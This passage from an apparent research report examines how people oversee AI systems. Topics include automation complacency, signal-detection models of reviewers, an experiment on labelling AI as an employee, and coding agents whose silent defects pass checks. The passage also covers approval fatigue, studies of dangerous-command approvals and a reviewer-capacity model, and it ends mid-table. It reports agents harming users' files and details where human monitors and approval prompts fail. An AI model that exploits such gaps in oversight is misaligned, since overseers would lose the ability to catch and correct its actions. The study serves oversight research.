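The second experiment also tested whether complacency grows with each success. Half of the students had seen 5 correct diagnoses before the final failure and half had seen 20. Six of the first group and five of the second followed the wrong diagnosis, so the longer record did not detectably increase complacency. If complacency develops gradually, most of it must have developed within the first few faults or during training.

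Seeing the aid fail once earlier in the day made more difference. Of the students who had seen such a failure, 2 of 44 followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of 44 among those who had not. Trust took around 20 correct diagnoses to recover from an early failure, but the students did not check less as their trust returned. Over the long session, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the gauges they needed, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. There were only 11 wrong decisions in total, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

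An aid can cause these errors and still be worth having. In the first experiment, students with an aid diagnosed nearly all of the other 18 faults correctly, while the control group averaged 91%. Over all 19 faults, that implies about 0.4 wrong diagnoses per person with the aid and 1.7 without it. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* similarly reports that people with an automated aid were 88.7% accurate overall and people without one 83.7%, although the aid led people to miss events that it did not announce. Loft (2023) likewise found in *Automated decision aids* that, in an air traffic control task, people with an aid were more accurate than unaided controllers when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong.

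### When checking less is rational

In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to how researchers had identified complacency. A person who checks a reliable system less often may be spending limited time well. Even the best schedule of checks will miss some failures, because nobody can look at everything at once, so a missed failure does not show that someone was complacent. To show that, a researcher must work out how much checking would have been optimal and find that the person did less.

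Suppose a reviewer at the insurance office spends $2 of her time checking a summary against its claim file. The check finds 80% of errors, and each error that gets through costs the company $100. If 5% of summaries are wrong, a check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $100 = $4, so it is worth doing. If the AI improves and only 1% are wrong, the check saves an average of 80 cents, which is less than it costs. She should then stop checking routine summaries, and the errors she misses as a result would be consistent with good judgement. But if each uncorrected error costs $1,000, the check saves $8 even at the lower error rate, and stopping would be complacent.

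In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. They assigned penalties to different ways of dividing attention and found that the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, which counts against the defence that people were right to monitor reliable automation less. When they applied the model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they should have. However, these people became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency would have made them less efficient.

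Their conclusion depends on the costs in the model, so it does not apply to every job. In the insurance example, whether a check is worthwhile depends on the error rate. But both calculations show why a fall in checking is hard to interpret without a standard for how much checking is worthwhile.

Manzey and colleagues could judge how much checking was enough, because they knew which gauges a student needed to confirm each diagnosis. Students in the first experiment opened fewer gauges as the session went on, but they dropped only the ones that were useful without being essential, and still opened about 93.5% of the essential ones. Most of the decline was a sensible way to save effort, not complacency. Moray and Inagaki's objection therefore explains much of the reduced checking in that experiment, but it does not explain the students who made a full check and took in nothing from it.

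Another difficulty is that what is best for the reviewer may not be best for her employer. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this mathematically. A worker deciding whether a job candidate is good can either follow a machine's signal or spend effort, C, to find out the truth. If a correct decision is worth 1 to the worker and C is 0.1, the worker investigates only when the signal has more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

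With a useless machine, this worker investigates every case and makes no mistakes (unless nearly all candidates are good or nearly all are bad). With a perfect machine, the worker never investigates and again makes no mistakes. In between, the worker accepts some wrong signals, so the accuracy of the final decisions falls before it rises as the machine improves.

Dell'Acqua acknowledges that the initial fall looks steeper than it would be in practice because the model assumes that effort always reveals the truth. The worker in this model accepts a small risk by choice, not through carelessness, because removing it would take too much effort. An employer who loses more than the worker from a wrong decision would want more investigation, and could get it by giving the worker a larger stake in being right.

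### Why an ideal reviewer misses rare errors

The prevalence effect can occur without boredom. Gawron's rule for the best cutoff implies that a reviewer who tries to make as few mistakes as possible will miss a larger share of the AI's errors when they are rare, even if her attention is unlimited.

To calculate how large a share, suppose that the evidence against correct summaries follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0, and the evidence against wrong ones follows a normal distribution with a mean of d′. Both have a standard deviation of 1. A summary with evidence x is then exp(d′x − d′²/2) times as typical of wrong summaries as of correct ones. If a proportion p of summaries are wrong and every mistake costs the same, she should report a summary only when that ratio exceeds the odds that a summary is correct, (1 − p)/p. Taking logarithms, she should report it when

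x > d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p]/d′

The response criterion is the distance from the midpoint, d′/2, to this cutoff:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p]/d′

She catches a share Φ(d′/2 − c) of the errors and wrongly reports a share Φ(−d′/2 − c) of the correct summaries, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x. If d′, her ability to tell errors from correct work, stays at 2.5, she catches a smaller share of the errors as they become rarer. When half of the summaries are wrong, c is 0 and she catches 89% of the errors. When 10% are wrong, c is 0.88 and she catches 64%. When 1% are wrong, c is 1.84 and she catches 28%.

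These figures assume that missing an error is no worse than sending back a correct summary, which few employers would accept. If the stakes attached to an error are k times as large, the best criterion becomes

c = ln[(1 − p)/(kp)]/d′

The table shows the result for 10,000 summaries, with d′ still at 2.5:

| Summaries that are wrong | Stakes of an error (k) | c | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
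|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.88 | 64% | 355 of 1,000 | 150 |
| 10% | 10 | −0.04 | 90% | 98 of 1,000 | 1,022 |
| 1% | 1 | 1.84 | 28% | 72 of 100 | 10 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.92 | 63% | 37 of 100 | 150 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.00 | 89% | 11 of 100 | 1,046 |

If a missed error and a false alarm are treated as equally serious, an AI that makes a tenth as many errors cuts the number the reviewer misses from 355 to 72. That is about a fivefold reduction, when the company might have expected a tenfold one. To restore her original hit rate of 89%, the company would have to treat a missed error as 99 times as serious as a false alarm and accept about twelve false alarms for every error she catches.

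The ideal reviewer predicts people's miss rates surprisingly well. In Miyazaki's search for tools among toys and clothes, students missed about 6% of the tools when half of the displays contained one. If they favoured neither answer, that implies a d′ of about 3.1. An ideal reviewer with that d′ would miss 38% of the tools when only 2% of displays contained one. The students missed between 31% and 33%. They may have reached that rate differently, for example by giving up each search sooner, but they performed no worse than the ideal at low prevalence.

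Improving the AI makes errors rarer, but it may also lower d′, because the mistakes it stops making are probably the obvious ones. Suppose the error rate falls to 1% and the remaining errors are subtle enough to reduce d′ from 2.5 to 1.5. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the ideal reviewer would now catch about 1% of the errors. Her check would be almost useless, and telling her to be careful would mainly produce false alarms.

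### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested how AI quality affects professionals by hiring 181 recruiters through a freelancing platform. Each recruiter assessed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so their mathematical ability was known. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

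One group had no AI. The other three received AI recommendations that were almost always right, right about 85% of the time ("good AI"), or right about 75% of the time ("bad AI"), and their instructions described the AI's accuracy. These recruiters first assessed four applications alone and eight with the AI, learning after each whether they had been correct. The main results cover the last 32 applications, which had no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

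| | Correct decisions | Accuracy including confidence (1–10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| Good AI | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Bad AI | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| Near-perfect AI | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the good AI did worse than those with the bad AI because they "fell asleep". The strength of the evidence depends on the measure. On the scale that includes confidence, the difference is borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). When only correct decisions are counted, it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.5). A recruiter whose confidence was better placed would score higher on the first measure even if they chose the same candidates to interview.

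The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the bad AI spent about 10 seconds longer on each application than those with no AI, while those with the good AI spent about as long as those with none. So the bad AI seems to have made people work harder, but there is little sign that the good AI made them work less than they would have alone. The groups did not differ significantly in how many sections of each application they opened. As in the life-support experiment, people who worked harder studied the same information for longer.

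The good AI alone would have been right about 85% of the time. The recruiters who used it were right 74% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. This is hard to reconcile with blind reliance, because they rejected too many good recommendations. They may also have accepted too many bad ones, but the paper does not report how many of the AI's mistakes each group caught, which is the most important number for a study of oversight.

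Popular accounts have overstated the result. In *Co-Intelligence*, Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI "or no AI at all" (quoted in Collins, 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*). In Dell'Acqua's results, recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those with no AI, though not significantly so.

The experiment supports the narrower claim that people study a case longer when they know their AI is often wrong. That is not a good reason to install a worse AI, because its mistakes would affect the employer whenever a recruiter failed to correct them. The employer could also try to get the extra ten seconds of study in other ways.

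### Reliability without company

These effects can occur even if the reviewer doesn't think of the AI as a colleague. The automation in the flight simulation was a monitoring routine, and the aid in the capsule was a panel of text. In Dell'Acqua's comparison, recruiters with the good AI and those with the bad AI both had recommendations on the screen. Any effect of the AI's presence was therefore about the same for both groups, so the difference in time must come from the AI's accuracy or from how the instructions described it.

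An ideal reviewer would use the same criterion if a careful human had written the summaries and 1% were wrong. So if an employer introduces a friendly and accurate AI and reviewers then miss more errors, the employer should not conclude that its friendliness is to blame, since its accuracy could also explain the change. To separate the effects of accuracy and presentation, a researcher would have to vary each independently, so that some people reviewed a poor system introduced as a colleague and others reviewed an excellent one introduced as a tool.

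The HBS AI Institute has since revisited the recruiter experiment in light of AI agents that write code and manage inboxes. The older findings probably apply to these systems, but the reviewer's job has become harder in some respects. The life-support system had nine possible faults, and two to four gauges were enough to confirm most diagnoses. No similar list exists for the ways a summary or a program can be wrong, so nobody can say exactly what a complete check would include. As a result, a reviewer can't know when she has checked everything necessary, and Moray and Inagaki's standard is harder to apply.

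An AI's accuracy also varies between kinds of cases. Suppose that 1% of summaries are wrong overall, but 20% of those about flood damage are. With equal stakes and a d′ of 2.5, the best criterion for flood claims is 0.55, and the reviewer would catch 76% of the errors in those summaries by using it. If she knows only the overall error rate and uses the best criterion for that rate, she will catch 28%. She would trust the AI far too much on flood claims even though her trust was right on average, and she could discover this only by catching the errors that her criterion makes her miss.

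## Whether calling the AI an employee changes how its work is reviewed

In a January 2026 experiment, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues gave all participants identical documents and varied only who was said to have drafted them. This separated the effect of how an AI is presented from the effect of its accuracy. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026), they report that the label had no significant average effect on any of their main outcomes. Managers who thought they were checking work by an "AI employee" caught about as many errors as those who thought it came from an AI tool.

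Emma Wiles, of Boston University, and her co-authors at the consulting firm BCG did find a difference among managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisational charts. In that group, managers checking an AI employee's work were less accurate and more likely to ask for a second review. Most of the publicity has been about this smaller group.

### Three accounts of the same documents

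Wiles and colleagues first surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. About 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said AI agents appear on an organisational or workflow chart. About a week later, 857 of them took part in the experiment, and 813 passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. The HR managers reviewed job descriptions, and the finance managers reviewed budgets.

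One group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. A second group read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on their department's chart. A third group read nearly the same description, but of a human employee named Alex. This third group shows whether people check less whenever they delegate to a subordinate, or only when the subordinate is an AI.

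The measure of accuracy, called F1, combines two proportions. Precision is the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors. Recall is the share of the real errors that the manager flags, which is the same as the hit rate. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A manager who flags ten passages in documents with 20 errors, and is right about seven, has a precision of 70%, a recall of 35% and an F1 score of 0.47. F1 does not count the correct work the manager passed, so it cannot separate sensitivity (d′) from the response criterion (c). Managers who flagged nothing received no score, so F1 also leaves out anyone who approved everything, which is where an employer would most want information. The accuracy results cover 713 managers.

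To measure escalation, Wiles and colleagues asked managers whether they wanted someone else to review the documents too. When saying yes carried no penalty, about 98% of the tool group did. The researchers then tied the choice to reward tickets. Managers who asked for another review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Those who didn't ask kept the tickets they had. Under these rules, only 46% of the tool group asked for another review. Finally, managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, their leaders and the AI system.

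The table gives the result for the tool group, followed by the change when the drafts came from an AI employee:

| Outcome | All managers | No AI on the chart | AI on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | 0.48, down 0.004 | 0.49, up 0.015 | 0.44, down 0.069 |
| Asked for a second review, with stakes | 46%, up 3 points | 45%, down 3 points | 50%, up 22 points |
| Responsibility assigned to self | 59%, down 2 points | 62%, up 1 point | 51%, down 9 points |
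| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 14%, up 3 points | 12%, up 2 points | 19%, up 8 points |

The estimated average effect on accuracy is close to zero. The 95% interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from a fall of about 0.04 to a rise of about 0.03. Calling the AI an employee is therefore unlikely to have reduced the managers' average accuracy by more than about a twelfth.

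Among managers with AI on the org chart, the 0.069 drop is 16% of the tool group's score. These figures come from a March 2026 draft and have barely changed in later versions. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* also gives 16% for the July version, subtitled "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight". Heil's November 2026 blog post *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, named after the paper, gives 17% for a version with a different subtitle.

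Recall and precision both fell in this group. On average, managers caught about 37 of every 100 errors when they thought a tool had produced the drafts and about 30 when they thought an AI employee had. The average precision scores imply roughly 16 mistaken flags with the tool and 18 with the AI employee. Managers caught fewer errors without making fewer mistaken flags, so they seem to have reviewed less effectively, not just become more reluctant to report errors.

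Wiles and colleagues attribute the change to whether managers feel the work is their own. A manager who drafts a budget with an AI tool treats it as their own work, as they would with a spreadsheet, and expects to verify it. If the budget comes from an AI employee, the manager is supervising someone else's work and can more easily see a mistake as the employee's. Some of the responsibility then shifts to the AI, which cannot bear it because nobody can discipline an AI or cut its bonus.

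### How far to trust the subgroup result

Wiles and colleagues assigned the three accounts at random, so comparisons within the subgroup are fair. However, the subgroup is small. The draft does not state how many of the 813 managers had AI on their charts, but the averages in the table are consistent with about 23%, the same share as in the survey. That would be about 185 managers, or roughly 60 in each group, with fewer for accuracy.

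With so few people, the estimates are imprecise. The draft's charts show 90% intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% ones and so exclude zero more easily. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from a fall of about 0.14 to almost no change. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, an experiment of this size would detect it only about half the time. Statistically significant effects from studies with so little power tend to be overestimates.

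The evidence is also stronger for some outcomes than for others. The published coefficients imply p-values for the difference between managers with and without AI on their charts of about 0.004 for escalation, 0.03 for accuracy and 0.06 for the manager's own share of responsibility. Wiles and colleagues tested many outcomes, and correcting for even two tests would raise the accuracy p-value above the usual 0.05 threshold. The escalation p-value would stay below it after correcting for about a dozen tests.

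This comparison would be stronger evidence if we knew the researchers had planned it in advance. The public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the outcomes, the three accounts and an expected sample of about 790, but it does not mention organisational charts, and the fuller analysis plan it refers to is not public. Heil writes that the split by chart was not the primary one the researchers had registered. In the comparison's favour, they asked about the charts before the experiment began, so the accounts could not have influenced the answers, and they had a theory of why the charts should matter. An employee label may seem like empty talk to a manager whose company has never given an AI a formal role.

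The researchers did not assign the charts at random, however, and managers with AI on the chart differed from the others in several ways. About 31% of them worked for companies with more than 10,000 employees, against 17% of the others. They were more often in the lowest of the three management grades (43% against 30%), and more of them had a boss who encouraged AI use (71% against 53%). Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, working in the technology industry or working for a large company produced the same pattern, and none did. Those three explanations are therefore less likely, but the checks did not cover seniority or a boss's encouragement. The experiment can't show that adding an AI to a chart would make a company's managers less careful.

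The human-employee group supports the result less than it appears to. Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treat AI employees differently from human ones, citing a separate analysis that compares the two. But its key figures are identical to those in the main analysis because it is the same statistical model with the human employee as the reference group. The model also assumes that describing the author as a human employee has the same effect whether or not AI is on the chart.

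When the researchers dropped that assumption, the human label appeared to raise accuracy by 0.052 and reduce escalation by 14 points among managers with AI on the chart. Among the rest, it appeared to lower accuracy by 0.014 and raise escalation by 3 points. By the researchers' reasoning, familiarity with AI agents should not affect how a manager checks a human's work. If these differences are due to chance, chance can produce gaps almost as large as the main finding on accuracy. If they are real, managers with AI on the chart respond more to any description of the author, and the explanation cannot be only about AI.

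The descriptions also differed in more than the label. The tool group had "recently started using" their tool, while ALEX-3 had worked for its manager for six months. Six months with no mention of trouble suggests a good track record, and people tend to check a system less once it has one. The tool group had also drafted the documents themselves, while ALEX-3 had drafted them for its manager. An insurance company that gave its summary-writing AI a name and a job title would therefore change only part of what Wiles and colleagues changed.

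### Asking for help or passing the buck

In an interview with HCAMag, Wiles describes the extra requests for review as managers "kicking it down the road", but asking for a second reviewer was probably the better choice under the study's incentives for most managers with AI on the org chart, because they caught well under half of the errors on average. When the AI was described as an employee, their decisions about escalation matched their actual performance roughly 68% of the time, compared with about 51% when it was described as a tool. Their decisions did not match their own assessment of their performance any better, though, so they may have made the right choice without knowing that they had done badly.

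A second review could also make up for the weaker first one. Suppose that every second reviewer finds 37% of the remaining errors, and that managers who ask for help have missed no more errors than those who don't. When the AI is called a tool, a manager catches 37 errors in 100 and asks for help half the time, so the two reviewers catch about 49 between them. When the AI is called an employee, the manager catches only 30 but asks for help 72% of the time, which again brings the total to about 49. The company gets the same quality but pays for 22 more second reviews for every 100 managers.

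This balance depends on second reviewers working as carefully as if they were the first, and some of the experiments on shared checking suggest that they would not. Wiles and colleagues did not follow the documents any further, so they cannot say which effect would be larger. Their results do count against the argument that the label encourages adoption. Describing the AI as an employee made managers more comfortable with the idea of managing one, but no keener to adopt AI tools.

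### "18% fewer errors"

Much of the coverage presented the subgroup result as if it applied to everyone. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), the firm's summary of its article in *Harvard Business Review*, reports that more than 1,200 managers identified 18% fewer errors when the AI was "framed as an employee". It does not mention the charts, and although roughly 1,200 managers took the survey, the 18% figure comes from only a subgroup's reviews. O’Donnell's *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026), in *MIT Technology Review*, also gives the 18% as a general finding, together with a 44% increase in escalation, which is the subgroup's rise from 50% to 72%. Across all managers, escalation rose by about 3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

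The 18% figure is also hard to match to a single measure. In the March draft, F1 in the subgroup fell by 16%, and recall (the share of errors caught) fell by about 19%.

Other outlets were more careful about who was affected. HCAMag reported that the label barely changed most managers' behaviour, and SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) noted that differences across the full sample were small. But SUCCESS described the 16% as a cut in "monitoring intensity", which the experiment did not measure. It also took the drop in requests for review from 98% to 45% as evidence that people skip costly checks. But the stakes rewarded managers who had done badly for requesting a review, and penalised only those who had done well.

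### Names, teammates and the feeling of control

Older experiments suggest that calling an AI an employee may change how people review its work, though they mostly measured trust and influence rather than missed errors. In *Can computers be teammates?* (1996), Nass, Fogg and Moon told some people that they and a text-based computer formed a team and would be judged together. These people rated the computer's information more highly than people working individually with the same computer did, and they changed their own answers more to agree with it. A reviewer who is more open to a teammate's suggestions could also accept more of its mistakes.

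Human-like presentation can also increase trust. Waytz, Heafner and Epley, in *The mind in the machine* (2014), had people use a driving simulator. Those whose self-driving car had a name, a gender and a human voice trusted it more than those whose car drove the same way but had none of these features. They also blamed the car less for a collision that another driver had caused. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers with AI on the org chart assigned more responsibility to the named AI. The two results need not conflict, because the car was not at fault, while ALEX-3's documents contained errors. But they show that a human-like name does not always shift blame in the same direction.

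Nyilasy and colleagues found that people felt more responsible for a bad outcome when their teammate was an AI than when it was a person. Wiles and colleagues found that some managers felt less responsible when the AI was called an employee than when it was called a tool. Both findings can be true if people think an AI employee can take more of the blame than a tool but less than a person.

A machine may also change people's sense of agency, the feeling of control over their own actions. Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues tested this in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (2020). People watched a balloon inflate and could give up points to stop it before it burst. Sometimes they were alone, and sometimes a small robot called Cozmo could stop it too. When people stopped the balloon themselves, they reported less control over the result if the robot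 could have acted instead. A mechanical air pump in the robot's place did not have this effect, so the effect seems to depend on seeing the machine as something that can act.

This fits the idea that managers give up some responsibility once they regard an AI as an employee. However, the robot could have done the participant's job at that moment, whereas ALEX-3 had finished its drafts and could not catch the errors in them. The insurance reviewer is in the same position as the managers if the AI only writes summaries. She is more like Cozmo's partners if it can also correct a summary after she has seen it, because she can then expect it to act if she does not.

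## How people oversee AI agents over many tasks and approvals

Besides writing text, an AI agent can take actions such as running commands, changing files and sending messages. Suppose the insurance company replaces its summary-writing AI with an agent that also pays small claims and emails customers. The reviewer now approves some actions before the agent takes them and inspects some of its work afterwards.

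Most of the evidence about overseeing agents comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents heavily. A coding agent usually works inside a restricted area of the computer, called a sandbox, and asks for permission to do anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent. In manual mode, 720 of them would have interrupted the user with a request.

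A person approving an action has to predict what it will do. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out. Inspecting finished work is easier in that respect because the reviewer can read the result, but some actions, such as opening a file of passwords, leave no trace in the finished code.

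### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people inspect an agent's work. The 36 participants knew at least basic Python, and each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent that wrote directly into the file. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Their code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand in each task, and the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

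In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a defect that made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, the defect was silent: the code was wrong but passed the checks. One silent defect was in a program that added up gym members' charges. The program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so a charge followed by an equal refund did not bring the balance to zero.

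Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. They missed or failed to fix the other 43, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first three tasks, confidence averaged 4.1 for the defects they missed and 4.3 for those they fixed, so an employer could not have found the bad work by asking people how sure they were.

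Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents did not correlate with success. Often delegating work to agents does not seem to teach people how to catch an agent's mistakes, although a study of this size could miss a modest benefit.

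The 39% figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund defect, but only one of 12 fixed a defect that merged back-to-back gym classes into one. More importantly, nobody worked without AI, so the experiment shows that people can miss many errors while overseeing an agent, but not whether the agent made them less vigilant. The same people might have missed as many defects in a human colleague's code, or made as many mistakes writing the code themselves.

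The usual causes of poor vigilance were also mostly absent. There were only six tasks, and two-thirds of them contained a defect, so errors were common. Participants wore glasses that recorded their eye movements, so they knew researchers were observing them. But they had little at stake, and one said the tasks did not seem important enough for much checking.

### Why they missed the defects

Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded what people did before handing in each task. Their counts show how far people got with the 43 silent defects that they did not fix:

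| What the participant did | Defects left in the code |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk that was not the real problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

General checks included rerunning the example from the instructions and asking the agent to check its own code. People who made these checks were active, but they had not worked out how the code might be wrong, so staying alert would not have been enough. Only five cases resemble those in the life-support experiment, where students opened the right gauges but did not take in the readings.

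People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though part of this difference must be the time the repair took. They also spent more of their time not typing in the successful tasks (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Typing and mouse movement per minute did not distinguish success from failure, and neither did heart rate. As in the circuit-board experiment, a manager who tracked activity would learn little about how well people were checking.

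Participants fixed more silent defects later in the session, with 10 of 36 fixed in the first three tasks and 18 of 35 in the last three. In between, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done, and some said they checked more carefully after learning that their solutions had failed. This fits the older finding that feedback helps people stay vigilant, but everyone received the results, so practice could also explain the improvement. Average confidence hardly changed.

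### After a visible failure

When a silent defect came immediately after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When a correctly completed task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people check more carefully, but that a single success may end the effect. They call the evidence suggestive because only six people contributed the 11 cases. The difference was just significant in a test that allowed for this (p = 0.046).

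Another result from the study makes it less convincing that a visible failure raised detection and the effect then wore off. People fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a set of three tasks. If the failure raised detection to 50% and the effect then wore off, detection should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%. The gain from 39% to 50% could easily be due to chance, so the statistical result depends mainly on six people who performed unusually poorly. Those six may have been worse at finding defects in general, since each person had the same order of conditions in both halves of the experiment.

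The life-support experiment provides better evidence that seeing a failure helps, and in that experiment the benefit persisted through many correct diagnoses. An employer shouldn't conclude from *Looks Fine to Me* that the benefit disappears after one success.

### How often people approve

Approval fatigue occurs when people who have handled many requests gradually start approving them without examining them. They may not feel tired. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts, but they also skipped reviews because of time pressure.

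Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 93% of the agent's requests. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97% and suggests that many users approve reflexively.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because most requests are harmless. In the OpenAI sample, an automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests. If those decisions were right, an attentive person would also have approved 99%, which is more than Claude Code's users do. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. This shows that they are willing to disagree with it, but plans and commands are not directly comparable because users can reject a plan as a matter of taste.

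As people gain experience with AI agents, they become less likely to approve actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

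Interruptions are a poor measure of vigilance, however. In 32% of cases, people interrupted to give missing technical context or corrections, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user already had enough help. An agent that works without asking also gives people more to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions may always have differed from those who gave up earlier. *SWE-chat* (2026), which analyses real coding sessions from outside the company, found that users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but objected to the agent's response after about 46% of prompts. Users pay attention to what agents produce, even when they rarely stop one mid-task.

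People who oversee an AI agent may pay less attention to its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven kinds of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files. About 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

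Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Developers who use agents heavily may both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Some of these approvals are reasonable, since a developer may know that a familiar command is safe. The survey cannot show how many dangerous actions were approved this way.

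### Dangerous commands among routine ones

To test how well people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in an artificial environment. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it in only 143 cases (13.6%). They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests.

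This looks like a steep vigilance decrement, but several details limit what it shows. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. Testers who had answered 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the start. The testers were also working on someone else's project in a test environment, where a destructive command might not matter to them. Anthropic was comparing people with its own automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands and which it was making the default for many customers.

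The fall from 17% to 5% in the share of dangerous commands that testers refused could reflect a change in their response criterion (c) rather than their sensitivity (d′). Suppose testers at first refused 3% of safe commands, the rate at which ordinary users refuse requests. Their d′ would then be 0.93. If d′ stayed the same while their refusals of dangerous commands fell to 5%, their refusals of safe commands would have fallen to about 0.5%, and c would have risen from 1.42 to 2.11. Anthropic does not report how often testers refused safe commands, so it is unclear whether they became less able to recognise danger, became more reluctant to refuse, or stopped reading.

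These testers would also have added little as a second check. The automated reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers should have caught about 16. The commands that the automated reviewer missed were apparently harder than average for people too.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of agents harming people's files and finds that failures in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had switched to automatic approval, some because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not make the command's effect clear. Accident reports cannot show how often approval works, but these do show that people can fail as overseers by turning off the requests altogether. Better concentration would not help those users,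 because they no longer have requests to review.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

If each request makes the reviewer less careful with the next, more oversight could make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. A guard program gives each proposed action a risk score. It allows the action if the score is below a threshold and otherwise sends it to a person. That person's reliability, r, is the chance of stopping a dangerous action, and it depends on ℓ, the number of actions reviewed so far:

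r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, s is the reliability lost with each review beyond that capacity, and r_min is the lowest reliability can fall. Turan sets s at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action among the first 25 actions. The chance of stopping one falls to 50% by the 50th action and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

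A dangerous action can get through because the guard allowed it or because the reviewer missed it:

expected number let through = dangerous actions the guard allows + the sum of 1 − r(ℓ) over the dangerous actions it sends to the reviewer

Suppose an agent proposes 125 actions, of which 15 are dangerous. The guard sends the 25 riskiest, including 10 of the dangerous ones, to a reviewer with a capacity of 25. She stops all 10, and the other five get through without review. If the guard sends all 125 instead, her average reliability falls to 48%. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the day, she stops about seven and lets through about eight, which is about three more than got through when she reviewed only 25.

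Turan ran the model on 125 hand-labelled actions with three capacities:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
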